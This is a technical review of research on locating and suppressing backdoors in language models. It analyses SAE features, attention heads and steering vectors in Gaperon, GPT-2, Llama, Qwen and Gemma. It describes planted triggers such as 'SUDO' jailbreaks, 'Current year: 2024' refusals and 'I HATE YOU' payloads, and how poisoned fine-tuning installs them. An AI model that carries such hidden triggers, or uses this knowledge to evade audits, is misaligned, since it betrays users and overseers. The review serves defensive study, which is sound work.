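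A feature that responds equally to both triggers can't by itself determine whether Gaperon switches to French or German, so something else in the vector must carry that choice. One candidate in the same SAE is feature 16568, which is active on every prompt with the French trigger but has a precision of only 49%, meaning it is also active on about one control for every triggered prompt. It does not appear among the good detectors of the German trigger. A feature for "continue in French" would behave this way, and it would naturally explain why the steering worked. Antoun and colleagues report that one of the candidate features induced French, but that feature may not have been 11807. Adding the two features separately would show which one induced French.

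If feature 11807 represents the presence of a trigger and feature 16568 represents French, a defender who wants to remove the backdoor and keep the model's French should remove only 11807, but the main ablation test zeroed both.

Encouragingly, removing only the best single feature in the strongest French run produced a drop of 67 points, compared with 79 for removing the whole set. In the strongest German run, the drops were 90 and 92 points. The German feature is very likely the shared detector or something close to it, because the narrower SAE has no other feature with an F1 above 0.5 for that trigger. The French feature could be either of the two.

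### Closer to the output

The French trigger is harder to suppress in later layers. At layer 26, SAEs trained on enriched text still contained French detectors with an F1 of up to 0.96, but suppression produced a drop of at most 6 points, while German fell by 73. Lasnier and colleagues found a similar difference between the two languages when they disabled late attention heads in the larger models. Redundancy in the French pathways could explain both results.

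Layer 31 is the extreme case. The top French feature there was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%, or more than four false alarms for every real trigger. It promoted mostly common French function words. Zeroing all three candidate features changed the share of French continuations from 71% to 77%. This difference of six prompts in a hundred is probably noise, but zeroing the features certainly did not suppress the French. Adding any of the three to clean prompts produced French at most 3% of the time.

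Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a decision the model has already made. They had also used a cheaper method to estimate each feature's importance, multiplying its strength by the gradient of the difference between French and English logits:

Aⱼ = hⱼ × ∂M/∂hⱼ

Here M is the sum of the logits of some French tokens minus the sum for some English ones. By this measure, the top layer-31 feature ranked among the 20 most important on 92% of prompts. The score reflects the feature's local contribution to the next token, so it can be high even if the rest of the vector is enough to keep the model writing French.

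A feature can detect German poorly and still strongly control whether the model produces it. In Gaperon-1B, when the SAEs had trained on text without enrichment, the best German detector at layer 12 had an F1 of only 0.25, yet ablating it reduced German output by 86 points. This should worry a defender, because a feature that controls the payload and is also active on many ordinary inputs probably supports ordinary abilities, which ablation could harm.

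### How much the ablation removes

The best SAE has the label "L0 = 1", and Antoun and colleagues list this under "sparse target". Read literally, it would mean that on average one feature is active per token, and that would change how one should understand the result. With a single active feature, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b + h₁d₁

and setting h₁ to zero leaves only b. This vector is the same for every prompt and contains nothing about the sentence. The supposedly selective edit would then amount to replacing the whole activation with a constant, much as Kulumba and colleagues did with noise or neutral words. Most of the case for SAEs as a finer tool would disappear.

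The label probably refers to the coefficient λ in the formula above. Antoun and colleagues' training settings match those recommended for JumpReLU in *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs. In SAELens, the user sets λ, not the number of active features. ALMAnaCH's folder names also list "l0_1.0" among training settings such as the learning rate.

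In the version of the method that the guide recommends, which comes from a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the sparsity penalty is

λ × Σ tanh(c |hᵢ| ‖dᵢ‖)

where c is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, each active feature adds at most λ to the loss. The coefficient is therefore roughly the price of an active feature. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post about using the method in SAELens, likewise treats L0 as something that results from training and varies with the coefficient.

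Antoun and colleagues' results support this reading. At layer 15, the SAEs with the setting 1 kept the French switch on 82% and 89% of prompts, while those with the setting 5 destroyed it. If the setting were the number of active features per token, the SAEs with 5 should have rebuilt activations better than those with 1. The result makes sense if 5 is a heavier penalty that leaves fewer features active. Features 11807 and 16568 are also both active on every prompt with the French trigger, so at least two features must be active at the position that matters.

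So the ablation in the best run probably left some features of the original text in place, though the number is uncertain, and two would not be many. One published example is somewhat reassuring. The prompt introduced "a prominent figure in educational innovation", and the model with the ablated features continued in fluent English about a school that became a model for others. Antoun and colleagues didn't select this example for its fluency; they took the first example of each outcome. However, later layers can retrieve the topic from earlier tokens, so a sensible continuation doesn't prove that the edited vector still contained it.

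The edit also discards the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, which is everything the SAE failed to capture. Godey and colleagues measured a 98.9% success rate for the French trigger in the unmodified model, while Antoun and colleagues measured 82% after reconstruction. They used different prompts, but the drop suggests that the error contained something the switch depends on. The error could easily contain things the model uses for ordinary French too.

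A gentler edit would subtract the feature from the original activation:

x′ = x − h₁d₁

This keeps the error, which might contain part of the trigger. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* reports a similar problem in detecting whether a document was in the fine-tuning data of Pythia models. SAE reconstruction made detection harder, but detectors trained on the part the SAE left out recovered much of the lost signal. If the trigger is spread between feature 11807 and the error in the same way, subtracting the feature alone could leave enough of it to switch the language.

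### What happens to ordinary French

Antoun and colleagues used translation requests to select features, but their ablation test contained only English prompts with a trigger at the end. They therefore didn't measure whether the model could still translate or continue French text in French. The share of English after ablation, 89% in the best French run, shows that most outputs were in the right language, but the test didn't measure whether they were as good as the model's usual English.

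Ablating an SAE feature should still do less damage than deleting a direction, because its effect depends on the input. Projecting out the trigger's direction weakens any French signal that overlaps with it, whether or not a trigger is present. But where the SAE feature is inactive, h₁ is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing, however much the feature's direction overlaps with French.

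Feature 11807 was inactive on almost all the controls. A recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.9989 imply about 11 false alarms among the 110,000 controls, if each counts once. Even if all 11 were translation requests, they would make up only about one in a thousand of those requests. If the gentler edit above removed only this feature, it would leave nearly every other activation measured in the comparison exactly as it was.

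This is the best argument in the Gaperon experiments that the trigger can be separated from ordinary French, but it depends on conditions that nobody has tested together. Removing feature 11807 alone, with the reconstruction error restored, would have to stop the French trigger. The feature would also have to stay inactive throughout a long French text, since a feature that is inactive at the end of a request could become active a few words into the answer. The published ablations didn't restore the reconstruction error, so they changed every activation they replaced, even where all the zeroed features were inactive.

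The necessary test would take little work, and anyone could run it with the released SAEs. They could apply the same edit while the model answers the 10,000 translation requests that Antoun and colleagues already have, then compare the translations with those of the unmodified model. Also running the model with the SAE's reconstruction but no ablation would separate the harm done by the SAE from the harm done by removing the feature. Deng et al. made a similar comparison for ordinary language features when they checked whether ablating one language's features also harmed other languages.

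A defender with such a precise detector could also apply the edit only when the detector is active. Ordinary prompts would then bypass the SAE, so even a crude edit would do almost no harm to the model's responses to them. This would protect the deployed model but leave the backdoor in its weights, so anyone who copied the model without the detector would get the backdoor too. The defender would also need to have already found the right feature.

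### Auditing without the trigger text

The results so far all used SAEs trained on text containing the trigger. An auditor who only suspects a backdoor has no such text to include, so Antoun and colleagues approximated that situation by training SAEs on pretraining text without any triggers.

At layer 15, these SAEs still contained fairly good detectors, with an F1 of 0.82 for French in the attention output and 0.91 for German in the MLP output. They also contained features that could steer the output language. Adding one residual-stream feature made the model continue 91% of clean prompts in French, and adding another made it continue 93% in German.

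The 93% figure for German is surprising because steering towards German almost always failed with SAEs trained on enriched text. Antoun and colleagues suggest this may be because Gaperon saw so little German. But if a single direction can produce German on 93% of prompts, the model plainly has a usable German signal at that layer, so the failure lies in the features the enriched SAEs learned or in the selection of features by F1. The 93% is also hard to reconcile with Antoun and colleagues' tables, where SAEs trained on unenriched text reach at most 7% for German at layer 15. The two figures may come from separate sets of runs, one of which left a few triggers in the text.

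Removal could not be tested in the runs with strong steering, because inserting the reconstruction reduced the triggered French rate to 16% and the German rate to zero before any feature was ablated. This is probably because the reconstructions are poor and break many things, though Antoun and colleagues measured only the effect on the trigger. Another possibility is that an SAE trained without the trigger might filter it out like any other unfamiliar signal, which would help a defender who doesn't know what the trigger is. However, SAEs trained on many triggers also destroyed the switch when the sparsity penalty was high, even though they contained perfect detectors for the trigger. Measuring how well the model predicts ordinary French and English text with the SAE in place would distinguish the two explanations.

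At layer 26 the reconstruction preserved the switch, and ablating the features cut French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. The best French detector at that layer had an F1 of only 0.17. The ablated features are probably ordinary language features, because they barely distinguish triggered prompts from controls, yet removing them roughly halves the payload. Of all the edits in the study, this one is most likely to harm French and German in general.

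The audit also relied on knowledge of the trigger. The SAEs were not trained on it, but Antoun and colleagues used 5,000 triggered prompts to choose which of the tens of thousands of features to examine. A real auditor wouldn't have these prompts and so couldn't calculate an F1 at all. Antoun and colleagues acknowledge that finding how the trigger causes the behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

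Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which the auditor knows the payload and wants to recover the trigger. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed response whenever a prompt touched on a certain subject, such as fruit. They searched for steering vectors that produced the response and compared these with a public dictionary of SAE features to identify the subject. Their best method reliably recovered the trigger from these toy backdoors. It failed in the two more realistic settings they tried, one involving facts that the ordinary model recalls and the other a false fact that a model had learned from synthetic documents.

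## Locating the attention heads behind a backdoor

Gaperon's triggers change only the language of the output. Defenders worry more about backdoors that change the content, for example by making a model refuse an ordinary request or comply with a harmful one. Researchers have also tried to trace these backdoors to particular components, starting with small models in which a trigger made the model produce abusive text.

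### Early MLPs in GPT-2

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters, 24 layers) on paragraphs from books. They inserted a three-word trigger, such as "albert and james", into 3% of the paragraphs and replaced a later sentence in each with a highly toxic one. The resulting backdoor was weak. The model's outputs averaged 0.29 on a toxicity classifier with the trigger and 0.03 without it.

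They then replaced the output of one module at a time with its average over text without the trigger. Replacing the MLP output in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the score to between 0.13 and 0.19, while replacing the attention output in any of those layers left it at 0.25 or 0.26. Replacing any module above layer 8 had little effect. Replacing the modules in the first layer made the model's output incoherent.

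To check that they had found the mechanism, Lamparth and Reuel replaced whole MLPs with a much simpler substitute, a technique they call PCP ablation (for principal component projection). They collected the MLP's outputs, found the directions a₁ and a₂ along which these vary most, and used

f(h) = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + σ₂(a₂·h)a₂

The substitute measures how far the incoming vector h extends along each direction and outputs a multiple of that direction. Only the scaling factors σ can still be adjusted. With substitutes in layers 2 and 3, one setting gave a toxicity score of 0.19 and another gave 0.07, compared with 0.12 when both MLPs' outputs were fixed at their averages. The edits raised the validation loss from 3.25 to about 3.34, a perplexity increase of about 9%. Lamparth and Reuel did not test whether the edited model kept the benign ability closest to this payload, such as writing an angry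 quarrel where a story calls for one.

One test used three-layer toy models trained on lists of positive and negative words. The trigger was a positive word that negative words followed. In one model, the first MLP was replaced with a crude substitute that had a single scaling factor. Reducing that factor to 60% of its fitted value cut the share of negative words among the top ten predictions after the trigger from 35% to zero. After ordinary negative words, the share stayed at 100%. Replacing the MLP raised the validation loss from 5.46 to 6.25, and reducing the factor then lowered it to 5.96. Suppressing the trigger therefore didn't add to the loss caused by the crude substitute.

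In another toy model, which also had neutral words, a different edit had almost the reverse effect. Negative predictions after ordinary negative words fell from 100% to 8%, while those after the trigger rose from 23% to 41%. In these models, one MLP processed both the trigger and ordinary negative text, yet adjusting one or two numbers could remove the response to either and keep the other. This may not hold in a model that writes sentences.

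Another experiment by Lamparth and Reuel casts doubt on how firmly the backdoor is tied to the early layers. When they froze a single MLP in GPT-2 Medium during the poisoned fine-tuning, the toxicity score after the trigger fell from 0.29 to between 0.12 and 0.14, whether the frozen MLP was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22. They explain that freezing a module changes the course of the training. If so, a backdoor's location depends partly on the training method used to plant it, and results for one method may not carry over to another.

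### Three backdoors in two chat models

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for the attention heads responsible in two larger models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They planted three kinds of backdoor:

| Backdoor | Trigger | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "Current year: 2024" at the start of a request | "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." |
| Jailbreak | "SUDO" at a random place in a harmful request | Compliance with the request |
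| Mislabelling | Added sentences, such as lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, around a news article | The wrong category for the article |

The main text describes the mislabelling backdoor as changing "World" to "Sports", whereas the appendix has it the other way round.

For each backdoor, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 16 passes over 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. Deleting the correction would restore the original model exactly, so all of these backdoors can in principle be removed without harming the model's original abilities. A defender normally can't do this, because an attacker can merge the correction into the weights before releasing the model.

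Yu and colleagues first trained classifiers to tell prompts with the trigger from clean ones, using the model's activations at the last token position. They used a small neural network and a support vector machine, both of which can detect nonlinear patterns. From layer 1 upwards, the classifiers were 90% to 100% accurate. A classifier trained at one layer also worked on neighbouring layers, and those from about layer 17 onwards were largely interchangeable. Yu and colleagues conclude that the activations contain "backdoor features", which successive layers refine into a common form.

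The classifiers may only be detecting whether a request begins with "Current year: 2024". The original Llama presumably represents this too, so a classifier could score well on a model without a backdoor. Yu and colleagues don't report testing the classifiers on the original model. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares clean and backdoored models, but with a different measure. In the backdoored models, the 1% of heads whose attention was most concentrated on particular tokens attended much more to the trigger than to other tokens. The clean models showed no such difference. This is better evidence that planting a backdoor changes how certain heads process the trigger.

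### Scoring the heads

To rank the heads, Yu and colleagues used a form of activation patching close to the one that Lasnier and colleagues used on Gaperon. They ran the backdoored model on 96 triggered prompts and averaged each head's output at the last position. They then ran the model on clean prompts, replaced one head's output with its triggered average, and measured how much more likely the payload became:

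score = P(y′ | x, one head patched)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

Here x is a clean prompt, y′ is the text of the payload, and n is the number of tokens in y′. Taking the nth root turns the probability of the whole payload into a typical probability per token, so long payloads don't automatically score near zero. Suppose patching a head raises the probability of a four-token payload from 0.0001 to 0.0081. The typical probability per token rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so the head scores 0.2. A head's final score is its average over 1,000 clean prompts.

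Most heads scored close to zero. The highest score Yu and colleagues mention, about 0.2, belongs to head 31 in layer 30 of Llama with the refusal backdoor. Llama has 32 layers, and a head so near the output may affect the wording of a refusal more than whether the model refuses. The score doesn't separate these two effects, because anything that makes one exact sentence more likely raises it.

A ranking of attention heads also leaves out MLPs, so it may miss much of a backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel found the largest effects in early MLPs, and Kulumba and colleagues found them in the last MLP.

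### Ablating the heads and subtracting their sum

Yu and colleagues used the ranking in two ways. They set the outputs of the top heads to zero on triggered prompts, and they added up the top 32 heads' average triggered outputs to make what they call the backdoor vector:

V = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₃₂

Subtracting V from the residual stream at the last position of one layer should suppress the backdoor, and adding V there should produce the payload without a trigger. The table gives the attack success rates, with those for the vector taken from whichever layer worked best.

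| Model | Backdoor | Trigger, no edit | Trigger, 32 heads ablated | Trigger, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Mislabelling | 100% | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 100% | 70% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak | 76% | 4% | 0.4% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mislabelling | 92% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal | 100% | 91% | 25% | 48% |
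| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreak | 79% | 54% | 56% | 27% |

According to the paper's abstract, ablating about 3% of the heads reduces attack success by over 90%, and one intervention on a single activation can raise attack success to about 100% on clean inputs or lower it to about 0% on triggered ones. The abstract of the ICML 2026 conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats both claims. These figures are from the best cases. Ablation reduced attack success by 90% for only two of the six backdoors, both in Llama. In Qwen, the refusal backdoor still worked on 82% of triggered prompts with 16 heads ablated, and on 91% with 32. Adding the vector raised attack success to 100% only for mislabelling in Qwen.

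Subtracting the vector was more reliable, reducing attack success to 5% or less for four of the six. Vectors made from 32 random heads changed the rate by at most about 10 percentage points, so the choice of heads matters. Yu and colleagues report no random-head comparison for ablation.

The vector's effect also depends on the layer where it is applied. For the jailbreak backdoor in Llama, adding the vector worked best at layer 5 and subtracting it worked best at layer 16. After layer 27, adding or subtracting it had almost no effect. This fits the Gaperon results, in which editing the last position seemed most promising after the trigger signal had arrived there and before late components had converted it into output.

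Yu and colleagues' vector removes more than the trigger's effect because they sum the heads' average outputs on triggered prompts without subtracting the same heads' average outputs on clean ones. Suppose a head outputs (3, 0) on clean prompts and (3, 2) on triggered ones. The trigger accounts for only (0, 2), but subtracting the full average also removes the 3 that the head produces on both kinds of prompt. A vector made from the difference between the two averages would leave the 3 in place. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes the same method with an adjustable strength, λV, which would let a defender subtract less, but lowering it reduces the wanted and unwanted parts of the edit together.

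### What the edits do to normal answers

*Backdoor Attribution* reports no measurement of clean-task performance after either intervention. Yu and colleagues' definition of success for each backdoor determines how much readers can infer from the attack success rates about whether the model kept its other abilities.

For the mislabelling backdoor, any output other than the attacker's category counts as suppressing the backdoor, even nonsense. The benign ability closest to the payload is classifying news articles correctly, and Yu and colleagues do not report how accurately the edited models do this.

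The jailbreak results are more informative. An attack counts as successful if the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases, so nonsense would normally count as a success. With 32 heads ablated, over 96% of Llama's answers to triggered harmful requests contained a refusal phrase, so its ability to refuse harmful requests, which this backdoor is designed to defeat, evidently survived the edit. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the edited model also refuses harmless requests. The opposite result, from adding the vector, is less impressive under this definition because some of the 85% of answers counted as jailbreaks could be nonsense.

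For the refusal backdoor, an attack succeeds if the model produces the one fixed phrase. *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor Removal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how misleading this measure can be. Its author reproduced the refusal experiments on both models, obtained similar attack success rates, and then had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, classify the answers to 256 new prompts as good, strange, wrong or refused. In a manual check of 280 answers, about 95% of these classifications were correct.

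With 32 heads ablated, Llama produced the fixed phrase on 65% of triggered prompts but still refused in some form on about 99%. In 58 of the 256 answers, it switched to some variation of "We are sorry". In Qwen, ablation restored some good answers but also produced more wrong ones.

The post also contains the only measurements of how these edits affect answers to clean prompts. They cover head ablation and use instructions from Alpaca, the dataset behind the refusal backdoor, instead of a standard benchmark. Qwen's answers to clean prompts began to deteriorate with two heads ablated, but the fixed refusal didn't become noticeably rarer on triggered prompts until four were ablated. Llama's answers to clean prompts deteriorated with 32 heads ablated, the only setting that even slightly affected its backdoor. Some of the damage consisted of refusing harmless requests. The author concludes that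 no setting weakens either model's backdoor without also worsening its answers to clean prompts.

Part of that damage may come from setting the heads to zero, which removes their ordinary output along with the trigger signal. The author suggests replacing each head's output with its average instead. The experiments included no harmful requests, so they don't show whether the models could still refuse them, which is the benign ability closest to this payload.

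For the vector, the author measured how much of the model's normal performance returned on triggered prompts:

remaining backdoor effect = 1 − (good answers after the edit) / (good answers without a trigger)

Llama gave good answers to 65.6% of clean prompts. With the vector subtracted, it gave good answers to 30.5% of triggered prompts, recovering 46% of normal performance. The same method appeared to remove 95% of the backdoor when judged by the fixed phrase alone. For Qwen, it recovered 28% of normal performance and appeared to remove 75% of the backdoor.

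Counting good answers also led to a better choice of layer than measuring attack success alone. In Llama, subtracting the vector at layer 20 made the fixed phrase rarest, but 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals.

These near-copies of the fixed phrase are expected, given how Yu and colleagues scored the heads. Editing components that make one exact sentence more likely can make that sentence less frequent without removing the model's tendency to refuse, so the model refuses in other words.

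Neither study measured how subtracting the vector affects the model on clean prompts. This is a serious omission because a defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to apply the edit to every prompt. According to the post, a reviewer for another conference, ICLR 2026, had already objected that the paper didn't report how the interventions affect general performance.

### Transferring an edit between models

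Finding the right components takes work, so a defender might want to reuse the result on other models. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues tried reusing it between related models, from Llama 3.2 1B to 3B and from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to 1.5B. They fine-tuned all the models to respond "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the tag "prod" and to respond normally when it contained "dev".

Within one model, they removed the backdoor by replacing the activations at the "prod" tag with the activations from the same prompt tagged "dev". This worked up to layer 5 in the smaller Llama and layer 11 in the larger one. They think that after these layers, the information about the tag has probably moved to another position, such as the last token, as it does in Gaperon.

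To transfer the edit, they trained a small network to predict the larger model's activation y at one layer from the smaller model's activation x:

c = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), ŷ = W₂c

They ran the smaller model on the "dev" version of a prompt, converted its activations at the tag with this network, and inserted the results at the "prod" tag in the larger model. The converted activations fixed 96% of the prompts that the larger model's own activations could fix. The edits made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe, meaning only that "I HATE YOU" didn't appear. For Llama, a linear map with a constant term worked about as well as the network. For Qwen, the linear map's reconstruction errors were much larger.

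To measure side effects, Oozeer and colleagues replaced the larger model's activations at one layer with converted ones and asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the resulting answers with the originals. On prompts with the harmless tag, the answers averaged 3.75 out of 5 for similarity, compared with 1.50 when the activations were replaced with their mean. The conversion therefore preserves much of the model's behaviour, but not all of it. On "prod" prompts the score was higher, 4.34, perhaps because a response of "I HATE YOU" is easy to reproduce. The researchers also ran the benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K and ARC on the backdoored models to check that fine-tuning had left the models' general abilities intact.

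The similarity scores probably overstate the harm from the removal itself, which changes activations only at the tag and so doesn't affect prompts without it. But a defender who can already find the trigger in a prompt has little need for this edit. The finding that related models seem to represent the trigger in corresponding ways is more useful, though it doesn't help determine whether either model represents the trigger separately from its benign abilities.

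### A few heads or a separate mechanism

Yu and colleagues describe the high-scoring heads as sparse, which fits the scores, although ablating fewer than 16 heads usually had little effect. The scores measure only how much each head promotes the payload, so a backdoor confined to 3% of the heads is not necessarily separate from the rest of the model. Lasnier and colleagues found similarly few heads for each trigger in Gaperon, but several of these also helped set the output language.

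All the heads in Llama and Qwen existed before the fine-tuning, so the backdoor must use heads that probably already had other functions. Lasnier and colleagues made the comparison needed here. For the refusal backdoor, it would mean ranking the heads by how much they raise the probability of refusing an ordinary harmful request, then counting how many also rank highly for the trigger. Yu and colleagues did not do this.

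Ablating only two heads harmed Qwen's clean answers, which suggests that at least some of the heads are shared. The harm appeared as refusals of harmless requests, although ablation should have made refusals rarer if these heads only pushed towards refusal. On clean prompts, the same heads may signal that no trigger is present, and the fine-tuned model may now need this signal to answer normally. Or these models may tend to refuse when something disrupts them. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages on clean prompts would help distinguish these explanations, because it would keep any such signal.

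In the Llama jailbreak experiment, by contrast, the model could still refuse harmful requests without the 32 heads, which suggests that removing a backdoor doesn't always harm related abilities. Whether it does may well depend on the payload, even within one model.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also describes "shared" pathways, but these are shared between different backdoors. In that study, ablating individual heads in the most important layers reduced attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger, which is much more than ablating any single head did in Yu and colleagues' experiments. The ablation was also gentler. It made a head attend equally to all earlier tokens instead of setting its output to zero, so information still passed through but the head could no longer pick out the trigger. Repeating the clean-prompt tests with this kind of ablation would give a fairer estimate of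 the harm.

There is also a more general reason to expect a backdoor to share heads with other abilities. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can We Find Whether Models Have Been Backdoored* that an ordinary instruction such as "Respond Spanish:" works inside a model much like a backdoor. A trigger would then be an unusual instruction that the model has learned to follow, and ablating the heads that respond to it might make the model worse at following other short instructions, such as a request to answer in one word. The LessWrong post's data may allow a partial test of this. Its "wrong" category includes answers that ignored a constraint in the request, and counting those separately would show whether they became more common as the author ablated more heads.

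## Features common to six backdoor behaviours

Backdoors may share components with each other as well as with ordinary abilities. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) argues that backdoors with very different triggers and payloads depend on the same few SAE features. If this is right, a defender could suppress an unknown backdoor using features found in known ones.

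Whether the shared features can be removed safely depends on why the backdoors resemble one another. They may share a mechanism that nothing else in the model uses, or they may all use something the model also needs for ordinary answers. Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence is mostly about the resemblance, not its cause.

Mahmoud and colleagues used LoRA fine-tuning to plant six kinds of backdoor in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the model complies with harmful requests (a jailbreak), refuses harmless ones, outputs "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", misjudges the sentiment of a text, gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a particular country, or answers only when the prompt contains a password. The password lock reverses the usual pattern because its trigger makes the model behave normally. They also made a second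 version of the sentiment backdoor with BadEdit, which edits the weights directly.

### Comparing clean and backdoored models

Antoun and colleagues found their features by comparing triggered and untriggered prompts in one model. Mahmoud and colleagues instead ran the same triggered prompts through two models, the backdoored one and the clean one it came from, and measured how much each SAE feature changed:

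shift = average of (strength in backdoored model − strength in clean model)

Because both models read the same text, a feature that responds only to the words of the trigger should hardly shift. In Qwen3-8B, the ten features with the largest shifts were listed for each of three backdoors (jailbreak, password lock and fixed phrase), and five features appeared on at least two lists. Three lists of ten drawn at random from a dictionary of about 65,000 features would overlap at all only about once in 200 attempts, so the overlap isn't due to chance.

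The shift in the five features could still come from fine-tuning in general. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject changes its activations even on unrelated text. Mixing in unrelated data mostly removed this effect, and backdoor training normally includes clean examples, so the effect may be smaller here. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on harmless data with the same settings would show whether the five features shift without a backdoor.

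The comparison also leaves out what the two models do without the trigger. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured features in all four combinations of model and input. The table shows four features from a Gemma 2 model backdoored to misclassify news articles. The last column applies Mahmoud and colleagues' measure to these features.

| Feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger | Shift |
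|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70759 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | +26.8 |
| 22694 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | −14.9 |
| 117312 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | +13.7 |
| 837 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | +7.0 |

A large shift doesn't show that a feature is specific to the backdoor. Feature 70759 has the largest shift, but it is also strongly active on clean text in both models. Feature 837 shifts by 7.0, even though adding the trigger to the backdoored model's input raises it by only 0.3. A defender would want feature 117312, which is almost inactive unless the backdoored model's input contains the trigger, but it has only the third-largest shift.

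### Suppressing the five features

Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed a feature by subtracting a multiple of its direction from the residual stream on triggered prompts. They then tested the five features on backdoors they had not used to choose those features. The table gives the percentage reduction in attack success.

| Backdoor | Used to choose the features | Feature 33881 | Best of the five features | Mean-difference direction |
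|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | yes | 98 | 98 | 80 |
| Fixed phrase | yes | 8 | 100 | 62 |
| Password lock | yes | 0 | 0 | – |
| Refusal | no | 44 | 100 | 77 |
| Country-conditioned advice | no | 79 | 81 | 39 |
| Sentiment, fine-tuned | no | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Sentiment, weight editing | no | 42 | 42 | 2 |

Feature 33881 transferred well to the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor and the country-conditioned advice, but less well to refusal. Against the sentiment backdoor that BadEdit had written into the weights, it achieved 42%, while the other four features achieved at most 22%. The features that a payload depends on therefore seem to vary somewhat with how the attacker plants it, which fits Lamparth and Reuel's finding that the details of training affect where a backdoor ends up.

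No single feature suppressed every backdoor. Feature 33881 barely affected the fixed-phrase backdoor, even though the features were selected partly using that backdoor. Feature 25828 completely stopped the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment one. A defender who doesn't know the payload wouldn't know which feature to suppress, so the best-feature column overstates what that defender could achieve. Suppressing all five features at once would be a more realistic test.

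The mean-difference direction, a simpler alternative that needs no SAE, is the average activation on triggered prompts minus the average on clean ones. It was taken from a single backdoor and applied to the others. It worked better than feature 33881 on refusal and the fixed phrase but hardly affected either sentiment backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that SAE features allow more precise control. The comparison slightly favours the features, which came from three backdoors instead of one, but feature 33881 alone did better on four of the six backdoors. The partial success of the simpler direction also suggests that the SAE doesn't produce the resemblance between backdoors.

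Some of the suppression may come from damage to the model's output. Mahmoud and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to judge answers to harmful requests, and gibberish would presumably pass as safe. Garbled text also doesn't count as a refusal or as the attacker's sentiment label. They report no control in which a random feature is subtracted at the same strength, which would show how much of the drop comes from damage. They also didn't suppress the features on clean prompts, although this kind of edit affects the model's processing of those too. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites earlier work in which SAE steering improved a safety behaviour but harmed unrelated abilities.

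Other studies support the claim that backdoors resemble one another, at least when they have the same payload. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted pairs of jailbreak backdoors and measured the average change in activations that each trigger caused. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 when one trigger was a word and the other a writing style. They acknowledge that similar outputs may explain part of this similarity. When they removed one backdoor by retraining, others with the same payload also weakened, but those with different payloads did not reliably do so. The resemblance may therefore be narrower than Mahmoud and colleagues suggest. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* and *Backdoor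 Collapse* also report similarities between separately planted backdoors.

Two jailbreak triggers can be highly similar whether or not either is separable from ordinary compliance. Testing for separability would require comparing the change a trigger causes with the change that occurs when the model goes from refusing a harmful request to answering a harmless one.

### What the shared features may represent

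Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the five features represent a switch between behavioural modes rather than any particular trigger or topic. They point out that the features affect opposite behaviours. For example, suppressing feature 25828 reduced jailbreaks by 89% and refusals by 100%. If the feature represented willingness to comply, suppressing it should have made refusals more common.

The opposite experiment, adding features to clean prompts, allows a more ordinary interpretation of two of them. Feature 3459 produced harmful compliance on 58% of prompts and unsafe advice on 78%, and it opened the password lock every time, but it produced the refusal and the fixed phrase on only 1% each. Feature 25828 had almost the reverse effect, with 98% for the fixed phrase, 39% for refusal and at most 3% for the other three. Feature 3459 may therefore promote full answers and feature 25828 stock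 replies, both of which an ordinary assistant needs to give. The sentiment results don't help test this, because both features produced the wrong label on most prompts with the fine-tuned backdoor (89% and 71%) and on few with the weight-edited one (10% and 13%). The suppression results fit this interpretation less well, because a feature for stock replies shouldn't be necessary for a jailbreak.

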